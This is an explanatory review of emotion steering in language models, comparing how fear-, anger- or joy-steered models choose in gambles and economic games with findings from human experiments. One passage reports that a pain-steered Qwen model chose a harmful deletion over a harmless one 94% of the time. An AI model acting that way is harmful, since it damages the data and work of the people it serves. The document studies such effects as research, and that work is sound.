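# Emotion-steered language models in economic games and risky choices

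## The question and the basic concepts

Emotion steering changes the numbers a language model computes while it reads and writes, by adding a pattern that researchers have linked to an emotion such as fear, anger or joy. Since the start of 2026, a few groups have combined the technique with the gambles and bargaining games of experimental economics to study whether a model steered towards fear or anger chooses the way frightened or angry people tend to. Most of the direct evidence comes from small open models, whose inner workings anyone can read and alter.

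*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of a model that must choose between 5 dollars for certain and a 10% chance of 100 dollars. The gamble's expected value, the average of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is 0.10 × 100 = 10 dollars, twice the sure amount. The unsteered model compares the expected values and gambles. With a fear direction added to its internal activity, the model writes about a dark sky and shaking, and avoids the gamble. The question is the same both times, and nobody has told the model to be afraid. This example illustrates the method and is not an experimental result. In the gambles that Tak and colleagues ran, the chance of winning was between 30% and 70%, and the expected value was within about 15% of the sure amount.

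Psychologists would call fear of this kind incidental, because its cause has nothing to do with the decision. An emotion that the decision provokes, such as anger at a stingy offer, is integral.

### Internal activity, directions and steering

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer computes a correction from the current list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds it to the current list. Engineers call the running total the residual stream. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026), a study of a model that reads both images and text, describes it as a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine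 how likely each token is to come next.

A model's internal activity is the full set of these lists, across every layer and token. This activity exists only while the model runs and is produced anew for each prompt, whereas the model's weights, the stored numbers set by training, stay the same between prompts.

An emotion direction is a list of numbers, the same length as the list that represents the model's activity. In outline, researchers find the direction for fear by running fearful texts and other texts through the model, then subtracting the average activity on the other texts from the average on the fearful ones. If the texts vary enough in topic, the difference should reflect what the model computes about fear in general, rather than about particular topics such as burglars or job interviews.

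Steering adds a multiple of that list to the activity while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activity at one layer and one token, v is the emotion direction, and α is the steering strength. For example, if the activity is (2, −1, 4), the direction is (1, 0, −2) and the strength is 0.5, the new activity is (2.5, −1, 3). The later layers compute with the altered numbers, so a small addition at a middle layer can have a large effect on the model's answer. A negative strength moves the activity in the opposite direction. Steering doesn't change the weights, and the model returns to normal as soon as the addition stops.

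Steering strengths from different studies are not on the same scale, so "strong" is relative to the model and method used. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, use values from 0.6 to 1.5 for their main results. Tak and colleagues normalize each direction to length one, then multiply it by 20 to 40 in Qwen-3-4B but by only 8 to 10 in Olmo-3-7B-Thinking.

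A much simpler way to get fearful behaviour is to ask for it, for example by telling the model to pretend to be a frightened person. Instructed emotion is emotion produced by such a prompt (Tak and colleagues call it in-context priming), and injected emotion is emotion produced by steering. The difference matters because an instruction gives the model a premise it can reason from, while steering leaves the prompt unchanged.

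### The rules of the games

Economists designed these games to measure motives by how much money a player gives up or risks. When a language model plays, the prompt describes the payoffs, the model replies with an option or an amount, and no money is paid. Tak and colleagues print one unsteered run in which Qwen-3-8B writes that as an AI it cannot receive money, reasons towards "Indifferent" between 20 and 30 dollars, and then picks the 30. "Choice" below means the answer a model gives, with no assumption that it wants the money.

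In the gamble, a single player chooses between a sure amount S and a lottery that pays G with a stated probability p and otherwise nothing. A player who cares only about the average payoff takes the lottery whenever its expected value, pG, is greater than S. A player who refuses such a lottery shows risk aversion.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a fixed sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Rejecting an offer of 2 dollars out of 10 costs the responder 2 dollars and the proposer 8, so economists interpret rejections of low offers as punishment for unfairness.

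In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has no veto, so the amount given away is a measure of generosity unaffected by fear of retaliation.

In the trust game, an investor sends part of a sum of money to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three, and the trustee decides how much to send back. The amount sent measures trust, and the amount returned measures reciprocity.

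In the public-goods game, several players each decide how much of their money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all of them, whatever they put in. Suppose four players have 10 dollars each and the pot doubles. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 20 dollars. If one player contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, that player ends with 25. A player's contribution shows how willing they are to cooperate. Neither Tak and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues include this game, so only related work connects it to the question about emotion.

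The prisoner's dilemma presents the same conflict to two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each might get 3 dollars. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so choosing to cooperate is informative.

### Why a choice is stronger evidence than emotional wording

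Simple arithmetic can make a model steered towards fear write that it is terrified. At the final step, the model scores each candidate word by multiplying its last activity h, entry by entry, by a list u stored for that word and adding up the products. Leaving aside some rescaling, the score is u·h. Adding the fear pattern v to h at strength α changes the score to u·h + α(u·v), which raises the score of every word whose list points the same way as v, in any context. Some of a pattern added at a middle layer can also survive to this step, because each layer only adds to the running total.

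Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, passed emotion vectors from Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 through the final scoring step. The "afraid" vector raised the scores of "panic" and "terror" and lowered the score of "enthusiasm". Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) report in *The Pain Axis* that their direction for pain similarly promotes "hurt" and "worthless", along with the Dutch, French and German words for pain.

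Some studies of emotion steering measure the emotional tone of the generated text. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) compares emotion classifications of generated sentences before and after steering, and finds that stronger steering generally raises the score for the intended emotion. This is good evidence that steering controls tone but weak evidence of any further effect, because a bias towards fear words would be enough to raise the fear score.

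Asking the model what has happened to it does not avoid the problem. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a test in which a Llama model had to say which of two topics had been injected into its activity. It picked the right one in 88% to 97% of trials, but its accuracy was in the same range when it had only the text to go on, because its steered answers were already about the ocean or bread.

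A choice between plainly worded options is harder to explain by a boost to fear words such as "panic" and "terror", because neither "Receive 5 dollars" nor "10% chance of 100 dollars" contains one. Tak and colleagues also shuffle the order of the options so that a habit of picking the first one isn't mistaken for caution, and Lin and colleagues rewrite answer options to remove emotional wording. If the model still picks the sure amount more often when steered toward fear, the added direction has affected something that influences the answer, not only its tone.

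A model's words can also fail to match its choices, which is a reason to record both. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) tests a steering direction for altruism and finds that it changes both the model's rhetoric and the sums it shares. At high steering strengths, though, the model's stated reasoning sometimes doesn't match its final choice.

Where the steering is applied also affects how to interpret the result. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities and steered only on the words describing some of them. Steering with "blissful" raised those activities in the model's preference ranking, and steering with "hostile" lowered them. The choices did change, but the method makes one option more or less attractive, much as a flattering or unflattering description would. In the gamble at the start of this section, the fear is not tied to either option, so a shift in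 risk-taking is closer to what psychologists mean by a mood carrying over.

A shift in one choice is weak evidence for the stronger claim that steering produces a state-like change. Such a change would alter choices across unrelated tasks in a coherent pattern, not only the words or topic of the output. Research on people suggests patterns to look for. For example, fear and anger are both unpleasant, but fear tends to make people gamble less and anger tends to make them gamble more. A steering direction that only made the output sound more negative should not reproduce this difference.

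However, coherent changes across tasks are not unique to emotion. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a direction from the dictator game and applies it to other games. In the trust game, the average investment rises from 16.4% of the investor's money to 43.2%, and falls to 2.8% when the direction is reversed. Public-goods contributions move the same way. These results can be explained without an emotion, so evidence of an emotion has to be a pattern that matches that particular emotion, not just a general shift towards kindness or caution.

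### Other ways to move a choice

Even a shift in the predicted direction has at least three explanations that involve nothing like an emotional state.

Steering may change a model's choices simply by disrupting its computation. Tak and colleagues quote Qwen-3-8B's responses to a choice between $105 tomorrow and $100 today. Without steering, the model answered that it was indifferent. With a fear direction at strength 100, the top of the range they recommend for that model, it repeated the instructions, strayed from the question, switched to considering which option was worse, and finally chose the $100 today. The choice alone could be read as a fearful preference for immediate money, but the written reasoning looks more like a breakdown. Lin and colleagues found that random directions, which have no intended meaning, shift choices about as much as emotion directions do, although the shifts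 don't follow the pattern that human studies predict.

Steering can also impair some behaviours and leave others mostly intact. When Tagliabue and colleagues steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model towards pain and told it to press one of two buttons, it chose a harmful deletion over a harmless one 94% of the time, while its accuracy on factual questions barely changed. They interpret this more as disrupted harm avoidance than as an attempt to escape a painful state.

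Word association is hard to rule out. In a sample prompt from Tak and colleagues, one option starts with "Gamble", the other ends with "for certain", and the model must repeat its chosen option verbatim. A fear direction could therefore produce fewer gambles just by lowering the score of the word "gamble", without changing how the model weighs risk. Removing emotion words from the options reduces this problem but cannot remove every association.

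A steered model may also be following a learned script. Language models train on human writing, which includes stories about frightened people and, very likely, summaries of the experiments themselves. When a model is instructed to show fear, the script can be visible in its output. In Tak and colleagues' illustration, the model's reasoning includes "since the user wants me to show fear, I will avoid gambles". Injection removes the instruction, but the model has still learned the script. Tak and colleagues suggest that their fairly consistent ultimatum-game results may reflect how well known the game and its emotional effects are. A script and a state-like change may not exclude each other, since Sofroniew and colleagues think models acquire emotion concepts by learning to predict what people in texts will do. Controls can help narrow down these possibilities, but a shift in choices alone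 cannot.

None of this shows whether a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on people under the influence of an emotion, and they state that such patterns do not imply subjective experience. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, stresses the same limit and asks whether these patterns even serve the functions that emotions serve in biological systems. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that researchers can study the functional role of pleasant and unpleasant states without first settling the question of consciousness. He also thinks that the studies he reviews, including the one by Sofroniew and colleagues, fail to distinguish such states from preferences, value judgements and role-play.

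## What human studies predict for risk, punishment, trust and cooperation

To judge whether a fear-steered model chooses like a frightened person, we need to know how frightened people choose. Psychologists and economists usually study this by inducing an emotion in some participants and then asking all of them to gamble, bargain or share money. Their results agree on a few choices and conflict on many others. They also conflict on the link between fear and caution, which Tak and colleagues and Zhou both take as a starting point.

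### Incidental and integral emotion in experiments

Van Well, O'Doherty and van Winden (2019), in *Relief from incidental fear evokes exuberant risk taking*, point out that incidental emotions give no good reason to choose one option over another. Experimenters often induce these emotions by showing a film clip or asking people to recall an emotional event. The participants then play what looks like a separate game, and the experimenters compare their choices with those of people who had no induction. Because the experimenters assign people to groups at random, the groups should not differ systematically in temperament, and any reliable difference in their choices is due to the induction.

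Integral emotion is harder to study this way because the game itself produces it. *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion* (2022) reviews work in which people report anger after unfair ultimatum offers, their heartbeats slow, and activity increases in the insula, a brain region involved in bodily feeling. Responders are also more likely to reject an unfair offer if it makes them angry. This doesn't prove that the anger causes the rejection, because strict views about fairness could make someone both angrier and more likely to reject.

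Steering resembles the incidental emotion induced by a film clip, but the film ends before the gamble begins, whereas researchers keep adding the fear direction while the model answers. This could affect the comparison because relief from fear can make people take more risks, as the title of van Well and colleagues' paper indicates, so the minutes after a frightening film may not resemble fear itself. The best human comparison for a steered model is someone who is still afraid while choosing.

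### Why fear and anger should have opposite effects

In 2000 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed that emotions carry over through people's appraisals, meaning how they evaluate a situation. A frightened person feels uncertain about what will happen and has little sense of control, while an angry person feels certain and in control. According to this appraisal-tendency account, people appraise the next thing they face in the same way, even when it has nothing to do with what frightened or angered them.

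Suppose a person must choose between a certain $5 and a 40% chance of $14, which has an expected value of $5.60. Leftover fear might make them act as if the chance of winning were 30%. The gamble then seems worth $4.20, so they take the $5. If leftover anger makes them act as if the chance were 50%, the gamble seems worth $7, so they take it. The 30% and 50% figures are illustrative. The account requires only that people treat the gamble as more or less threatening than the odds warrant, even if they remember the stated odds correctly.

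A simpler theory sorts emotions only by valence, meaning whether they are pleasant or unpleasant. In the simplest version of the affect-as-information account, people treat their mood as evidence about whatever they are judging, so a bad mood makes a gamble look bad whether the mood is fear, anger or sadness. The two theories differ on anger. Angry people should choose like frightened people if only valence matters, but more like happy people if certainty and control matter.

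Lerner and Keltner tested their account in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) and, in Zhou's summary, found that fear made people more risk-averse, while anger, like happiness, increased perceived control and risk-seeking. Tak and colleagues note that the contrast appears both when the emotions occur naturally and when experimenters induce them. Naturally fearful people may differ from naturally angry people in many other lasting ways, so comparing their choices doesn't isolate the emotion's effect. Inducing the emotion does isolate it, but a few minutes of film may produce a weaker or shorter emotion than daily life does.

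If fear works through appraisals, frightened people should both avoid risks and estimate them as higher. An experimenter can therefore ask separately for a probability estimate to check whether the emotion has changed the person's view of the situation or only their final answer.

Emotion could also make people's choices less consistent without pushing them in any particular direction. Tak and colleagues distinguish two views in the human literature. In one, emotion overrides deliberation, so a person might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or refuse a good gamble and accept a worse one. In the other, emotion changes what people want, but their choices remain consistent with their new preferences. A fearful person would then refuse many gambles but still accept one with a high enough payoff.

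### What experiments on risk have found

In a meta-analysis pooling the results of many studies, Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020) found that fear went with fewer risky decisions and higher estimates of risk, as the appraisal-tendency account predicts. Zhou relies on this meta-analysis, as do Tak and colleagues, who combine it with two others, by Bartholomeyczik and colleagues (2022) and Marini (2023). Tak and colleagues conclude that fear and anxiety tend to reduce risk-taking while anger and, to a lesser extent, happiness tend to increase it, though the effects vary across tasks.

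In *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab*, Marini (2023) tried to explain that variation with a meta-analysis of experiments on incidental happiness, sadness, fear and anger. It contains 114 effect sizes, which express the difference an emotion made on a common scale, from only 26 articles. Effect sizes from the same article can share a procedure or sample, so 114 overstates the number of independent tests of the link between emotion and risk-taking.

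A much larger experiment has since cast doubt on it. For *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026), Dong, Dreber and colleagues recruited 7,000 people through Prolific, an online service that supplies paid research participants, and published a detailed analysis plan in advance. Five groups watched film clips intended to produce calm, happiness, fear and anxiety, sadness, or a mixture of sadness, anger and disgust, while a control group saw no clip. All six groups then made risky choices with money at stake. Another group rated the emotions in the clips without doing the risk task. The clips had large effects on the intended emotions, but the researchers found no difference in risk-taking between the pleasant and unpleasant clips, or between the clips and the control group.

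The experiment was large enough that a strong general effect of fear on gambling should have been visible. Divided evenly over seven groups, 7,000 participants would give 1,000 per group. At the usual 5% significance level, a comparison of two groups of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of an eighth of a standard deviation, which is small by the standards of psychology.

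Even so, the experiment provides weaker evidence about anger than about fear, because anger appeared only in a mixture with sadness and disgust. If those emotions make people more cautious, they could have cancelled out anger's effect. Lerner and Keltner's sharp contrast between fear and anger therefore remains untested at this scale. Dong and colleagues also limit their conclusion to their own setting. Watching a clip at home may not frighten people as much as a real threat does, but that limitation applies equally to the many laboratory studies that used clips and did report an effect.

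The older studies may have overstated the effect, since journals have tended to publish positive findings more readily than null ones. Or carry-over may depend on the people and the task. Masters and colleagues (2025), in *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, found that incidental emotion affected how people valued risky options, but only in men. The effects were stronger when the emotion came from a more lifelike stimulus and when the odds were unknown. Comparing participants' own reports of their emotions with their valuations also cast doubt on some links that earlier work had claimed between particular emotions and risk.

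The amount of money at stake may matter too. In an experiment that induced joy, fear and sadness at different stakes, sadness made people more risk-averse only when the stakes were low or imaginary. None of the emotions changed people's choices when the stakes were very high. Language models don't win or lose real money, so if this pattern is general, the relevant comparison is with people whose choices are also hypothetical.

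The evidence on pleasant emotion is mixed as well. *Influence of affect on beliefs preferences and financial decisions* (Kuhnen and Knutson, 2011) describes an earlier experiment in which people made riskier investments after seeing strongly positive images unrelated to money. The images increased activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. The experiment supports the prediction that happiness increases risk-taking. However, other experimenters have reported more risk aversion after both positive and negative moods, and Dong and colleagues found no effect of happiness.

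These conflicts make it harder to say what counts as a human-like result. A fear-steered model that strongly and consistently avoided gambles would match appraisal-tendency theory and the older literature better than it matched the 7,000 people in the largest experiment. A model could produce that result by having learned the textbook account of fear. Agreement with the predicted direction is therefore stronger evidence that the model follows a known psychological pattern than that it behaves as people do.

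### Losses, unknown odds and the demand for evidence

Fear may also make people more sensitive to possible losses. Tak and colleagues cite an experiment by Schulreich and colleagues (2016) in which incidental fear had this effect. Most people dislike losing 10 dollars more than they like winning 10. Economists measure this loss aversion with λ, the dollars of possible gain needed to make up for each dollar of possible loss. Someone with λ = 2 would accept a coin toss that could lose them 10 dollars only if they could win at least 20. If fear raised λ to 2.5, they would need a possible win of at least 25 dollars.

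Tak and colleagues cite Baillon and colleagues (2016), who found that incidental sadness weakens ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown odds even when nothing suggests that the unknown odds are worse. For example, people would often rather bet on drawing a red ball from a bag with 50 red and 50 black balls than from a bag with an unknown mixture. The sadness finding is useful for testing steered models because general gloominess would probably make the unknown bag look worse. If a sadness direction makes a model more willing to bet on the unknown bag, pessimism alone can't explain the result.

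Tak and colleagues cite Schulreich and colleagues (2014), who found that happier people gave more weight to the chance of winning, especially when the chance was small. A happy person might treat a 5% chance as if it were closer to 10%, while treating an 80% chance almost normally. Happiness should therefore mainly increase the appeal of gambles with a small chance of winning.

Fear can also affect how much evidence people want before they decide. Some psychologists model a decision as a process of accumulating noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. Fear might change how fast people accumulate evidence, or it might raise the threshold so that they wait longer to decide. Zhou cites studies that fit such models to people's emotional decisions, and describes fear as making judgements more cautious and more demanding of evidence.

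That finding leads to an ambiguous prediction for Zhou's task, in which a model judged whether earthquake-damaged buildings were unsafe. A frightened inspector should be slower to declare a building unsafe if fear makes people want more evidence before any judgement, but quicker if fear makes dangers seem likelier. Zhou expects the second effect, reasoning that fear produces pessimistic estimates of risk. Both effects could be called "caution", and the human studies of gambling don't show which would dominate when the cautious action is to raise an alarm.

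### Rejecting unfair offers

Experiments on the ultimatum game agree with each other more than experiments on risk do, at least about unpleasant emotions in general. According to the summary in *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022), responders often reject offers below 30% of the total even when no emotion is induced. Inducing positive emotions makes them more likely to accept low offers, while inducing negative emotions makes them more likely to refuse. The studies of induced emotions include Moretti and di Pellegrino (2010) on disgust, Harlé and Sanfey (2010), and three others.

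On this evidence, the ultimatum game is good for detecting an unpleasant emotion but not for identifying which one. Fear and anger should have opposite effects on a gamble, but if negative emotion generally increases rejection, both should lead to more rejections of unfair offers. A steering direction that encoded only unpleasantness would therefore pass the test whether researchers labelled it fear, anger or another negative emotion. They would need another game to show that their "anger" direction represented anger specifically.

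One experiment suggests that valence is the wrong way to group emotions even in this game. Disgust and serenity, which tend to make people withdraw, led to more rejections than a neutral state or than anger and amusement, which tend to make people approach. Serenity is pleasant but led to more rejections than anger, so the result fits neither the idea that unpleasant emotions increase rejection nor the idea that anger makes people punish. Disgust is the only one of the four emotions whose effect is consistent with all of these ideas.

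Anger has been especially prominent in explanations of punishment. *The interpersonal effects of emotion on rejection of severely unfair ultimatum proposal* says the literature consistently shows that unfair offers induce anger and that rejecting them is related to aggression and the escalation of conflict. Researchers make a similar argument about games in which onlookers pay to punish someone for treating a third person unfairly. The unfairness triggers anger, envy or disgust, which they think motivates the punishment.

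Heffner and FeldmanHall (2022), in *A probabilistic map of emotional experiences during competitive social interactions*, found that punishing and uncooperative choices went with a range of moderately intense negative emotions, such as sadness and disappointment, and only weakly with anger. They had players in the ultimatum game, the prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game rate their feelings without emotion labels, then used machine learning to classify the emotions those ratings most resembled. Earlier work found more anger, possibly because asking players directly how angry they feel suggests to them that they ought to be angry.

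Their result concerns emotions that arose during the games, so it doesn't show how anger from an unrelated film would affect play. It still weakens the case for expecting an anger-steered model to punish more. If such a model accepts low offers or keeps contributing to a public-goods pot, its behavior conflicts with a common assumption about people, but not clearly with how people behave.

### Generosity, trust and cooperation

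Whether joy makes people more generous or more selfish depends partly on the game. Lin and colleagues expect positive emotions to increase trust, sharing and cooperation, but Tan and Forgas (2010) found a result in the opposite direction in the dictator game. *Fairness, not Emotion, Drives Socioeconomic Decision Making* (2024) cites their study, *When happiness makes us selfish, but sadness makes us fair*.

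These claims can both be true, because investors in the trust game may send money out of self-interest. An investor who sends 5 dollars, which the experimenter triples to 15, may expect the trustee to return more than 5. Happiness could make investors more optimistic about that return, so they would send more without becoming any kinder. A happy responder who accepts a bad ultimatum offer isn't necessarily generous either, since the responder also gains by accepting. Only the dictator game removes these self-interested reasons, and Tan and Forgas found that happiness made players less fair in that game.

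Ultimatum offers are similarly ambiguous, because a proposer may offer half out of fairness or out of fear that a lower offer would be rejected. In *The Effect of Emotional States on Decision Making*, a master's thesis, Çıbık (2017) induced emotions with films and had participants play ultimatum, trust and dictator games. Sad participants were less motivated by fear of rejection than happy ones. A sad proposer and a happy proposer may therefore make the same offer for different reasons. Comparing their offers with their dictator gifts, which cannot be rejected, is one way to separate these motives.

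Some studies vary the other player's facial expression rather than the chooser's mood. Responders tend to accept more offers from a proposer who looks happy, and may reject more from one who looks sad, disgusted or afraid. These results show how people react to someone else's apparent emotion. They are a poor guide to how a steered model will behave, because it receives the same description of its partner as an unsteered one.

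Evidence from the prisoner's dilemma is limited. In *Exploring the impact of positive and negative emotions on cooperative behaviour*, Kjell and Thompson (2013) confirmed that their tasks induced the intended emotions, then assigned 95 people to one of three emotional conditions and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The induced emotions had no significant main effect on cooperation, but participants' existing tendency to cooperate did.

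With only about 32 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so its null result is much weaker evidence than the one from Dong and colleagues. Repeated play also makes the result harder to interpret, because players can learn that defection provokes retaliation and cooperate for that reason, whatever their mood. Kjell and Thompson raise trial-and-error strategies as a possible explanation, along with the difference between emotions that come from the game and those that come from outside it.

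Theory doesn't settle whether happiness increases cooperation, because mood could affect cooperation in more than one way. A good mood might make people care more about the other player, or it might change how carefully they think about the consequences of defecting. If these effects oppose each other, the result could depend on how long the game lasts and how obvious its incentives are.

### The prediction table of Lin and colleagues

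Lin and colleagues used human studies to predict how six emotions would affect play in seven games. The games include the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the ultimatum game. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both hunt it, but either can catch a smaller prize alone. The escalation game is an auction in which a losing bidder also pays, so people may keep bidding to avoid accepting a loss. In the sealed-bid auction, players submit hidden bids and pay what they bid whether or not they win.

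The seventh game is the beauty contest, named after a comparison by the economist John Maynard Keynes. In a common version, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, their average should be about 50, so the best choice is about 33. A player who expects the others to choose 33 should choose 22. The number of such steps a player takes is their depth of reasoning, and repeating the steps indefinitely leads to 0.

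To find the human predictions, Lin and colleagues searched open scholarly indexes and repositories on January 6, 2026, and followed citations from influential papers, including those of Lerner and Keltner. They included experiments that used one of the seven games or a task with a similar structure, and coded the direction of each effect. They called evidence "direct" if the experiment used the game itself and "mapped" if they inferred the prediction from another task. Where the evidence was sparse or conflicting, they used the appraisal-tendency account to choose a direction.

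Their predictions for happiness are more cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, more stag hunting, more trust and higher auction bids, with a neutral or weak effect on escalation and on the depth of reasoning. They predict that anger will increase persistence in the escalation game, rejection of ultimatum offers and auction bids, and reduce the depth of reasoning in the beauty contest. For the stag hunt they expect anger to have little effect. The other four emotions have these predictions:

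| Game and behaviour | Disgust | Fear | Sadness | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperating | Less | Neutral or weak | Neutral or weak | Neutral or weak |
| Stag hunt: choosing the stag | Neutral or weak | Less | Neutral or weak | Neutral or weak |
| Escalation game: persisting | Neutral or weak | Less | Neutral or weak | Neutral or weak |
| Trust game: sending money | Less | Less | Neutral or weak | Neutral or weak |
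| Ultimatum game: rejecting | More | More | More | Neutral or weak |
| Sealed-bid auction: overbidding | Less | Less | More | More |
| Beauty contest: depth of reasoning | Neutral or weak | Neutral or weak | Neutral or weak | Neutral or weak |

Sixteen of these 28 entries are neutral or weak, including six of the seven for surprise. Neutral entries count as zero in the measure of aligned drift, so the match between a surprise-steered model and people depends entirely on the auction. A neutral entry can mean either that experimenters looked for an effect and found little, or that they had too little evidence to predict one.

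Lin and colleagues coded evidence as direct or mapped, but their table doesn't show which code each entry received or which studies it is based on. Other experiments directly support the predictions that disgust and sadness increase ultimatum rejections, as well as the prediction about anger in the beauty contest. In a preregistered beauty contest experiment, angry participants chose numbers further from the theoretical solution and earned less. A second experiment showed that not all negative emotions have this effect.

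However, the beauty-contest result has a drawback as a test of steering. Anger made people reason less well, but almost any disturbance to a model's computation would also make the model reason less well. If a steered model picked numbers further from 0, researchers would need to compare it with a model steered along a random direction before attributing the change to anger.

The predictions for the escalation game and auctions rely more on evidence from different kinds of tasks. Lin and colleagues drew on evidence such as escalation-of-commitment tasks for the escalation game, and on tasks about ownership and pricing for auctions. These transfers are reasonable but uncertain, because continuing to fund a failing project differs from raising a bid that another person can answer, and someone who asks a high price for a mug they own is not bidding against opponents.

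The review was meant to cover people's incidental emotions, but its eligibility rules also admitted experiments on emotional expressions. Evidence about how people respond to a partner's angry face may therefore have contributed to predictions about players who are angry themselves. Lin and colleagues acknowledge possible publication bias and the problem of transferring results between one-shot and repeated games.

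When a prediction in the table comes from theory, a steered model that agrees with it shows only a match with the appraisal-tendency account, because there may be no clear human behaviour to compare it with. Such agreement is still informative if the predictions differ between emotions, but it cannot replace data from people playing the same game.

### How firm the predictions are

In the table below, "firm" means several experiments that induced the emotion found effects in the same direction. "Contested" means the evidence conflicts or rests on a result that still needs replicating. "Untested" means the prediction rests on theory, a different task or an entry in Lin and colleagues' table that has no identified experiment to support it.

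| Prediction | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust and sadness increase rejection of low ultimatum offers | Firm | Several induction experiments link negative emotion to rejection |
| Fear reduces gambling | Contested | Meta-analyses support it, but Dong and colleagues found no effect |
| Anger increases gambling | Contested | Older studies support it, and the largest experiment did not isolate anger |
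| Happiness increases gambling | Contested | Experiments disagree, and the largest found no effect |
| Fear increases sensitivity to losses | Contested | Tak and colleagues cite a single experiment |
| Sadness reduces aversion to unknown odds | Contested | Tak and colleagues cite a single experiment |
| Anger increases rejection of low ultimatum offers | Contested | Anger at the offer goes with rejection, but anger from elsewhere may not increase it |
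| Happiness reduces rejection of low ultimatum offers | Contested | Most induction studies support it, but serenity increased rejection |
| Happiness increases dictator giving | Contested | Tan and Forgas found more selfishness |
| Happiness increases cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Contested | Kjell and Thompson found no effect in a small sample |
| Anger increases punishment and free-riding in public-goods games | Contested | Heffner and FeldmanHall found only a weak link with anger |
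| Anger reduces depth of reasoning in the beauty contest | Contested | A preregistered experiment supports it, but needs repeating |
| Happiness increases trust, while fear and disgust reduce it | Untested | Lin and colleagues list no studies for these entries |
| Fear increases rejection of low ultimatum offers | Untested | The prediction may come from negative emotion in general |
| Fear reduces stag hunting and escalation | Untested | Theory and similar tasks suggest it |
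| Emotions change auction bids | Untested | Much of the evidence comes from pricing tasks |

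## Building an emotion direction and checking that it works

To test any of these predictions on a language model, researchers need a direction that represents the emotion they name, not just unpleasantness, a writing style or a topic common in frightening texts. They collect emotional text, record the model's activity as it processes the text, and compute a contrast. They then choose which layers to steer and how strongly, and add the direction while the model generates its answer. Research groups make different choices at each step, so the "fear directions" in two studies may represent quite different things.

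Lin and colleagues use their directions in economic games, as do Tak and colleagues. Sofroniew and colleagues use theirs to study other behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tak and colleagues take their method from their group's earlier paper, *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025), which compared prompting, extra training and steering as ways to give four open models an emotion or a personality.

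### Emotional material

Lin and colleagues start from crowd-enVENT, a collection of short event descriptions that crowd workers wrote and other workers checked. They keep the descriptions of anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness and surprise that have an agreement score of at least 80%, remove near-duplicates, and have GPT-5.2 rewrite the rest in a uniform style. This leaves 241 texts, or about 40 per emotion.

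They also checked whether writing style alone could predict the emotion. A classifier given only the proportions of nouns, verbs, adjectives and other word types picked the right emotion 27% of the time, compared with 17% by chance, so style predicts emotion only slightly. This check didn't test for topic, which is probably the greater risk with so few texts. If several of the 40 fearful descriptions happen to involve cars, the fear direction could partly represent cars.

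Tak and colleagues use GoEmotions, a large set of Reddit comments that annotators labelled using 27 emotion categories plus neutral. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that directions built from these comments worked better than directions built from sentences they had written for the purpose, which were cleaner but far less varied.

However, in the version that worked best, the text first tells the model to pretend to be a human experiencing the emotion, then gives it a comment to continue in the same tone. One of the comments labelled as fearful is about a girl with a sore finger who might end up needing braces, so much of the fear may come from the instruction. If Tak and colleagues kept this wording, the emotion they injected came partly from telling a model to act it out. Their steered model receives no such instruction when it faces a gamble, but the added direction may represent acting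 frightened as much as fear.

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write its own short stories for 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate". It wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or 1,200 per emotion. Using the same topics for every emotion should largely cancel out the effect of topic. But the stories portray fear, for example, as Claude conventionally writes it, which makes it harder to rule out that the model follows a script when researchers steer it.

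### Recording the activity

A model produces a list of numbers at every token of a text, so researchers must decide which lists to use. Lin and colleagues use the list at the last token, when the model has read the whole description, but this list also reflects what the model is about to write. Sofroniew and colleagues instead average the lists from the 50th token onwards, when the emotion in the story should be apparent.

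Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared last-token and all-token directions in Llama-3.1-8B, using the same comments, layers and strength. In multiple-choice questions about its own state, the model named the intended emotion 51% of the time with the last-token direction and 99% of the time with the all-token direction, which also produced more fluent text. The result may not carry over to other models or to Lin and colleagues' texts, but it suggests that the last token is a poor source for an emotion direction.

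### Computing the contrast

Write μ_fear for the average activity on fearful texts. Sofroniew and colleagues subtract the average over all emotions:

v = μ_fear − μ_all

They then remove patterns that have nothing to do with emotion. They run emotionally neutral transcripts through the model, find the main directions p₁, p₂, … along which its activity varies, and subtract whatever part of v lies along them:

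v′ = v − (v·p₁)p₁ − (v·p₂)p₂ − …

They include enough of these directions to account for half of the variation on the neutral transcripts. Their main findings also hold without this step.

Tak and colleagues train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the activity h whether a comment is fearful or neutral:

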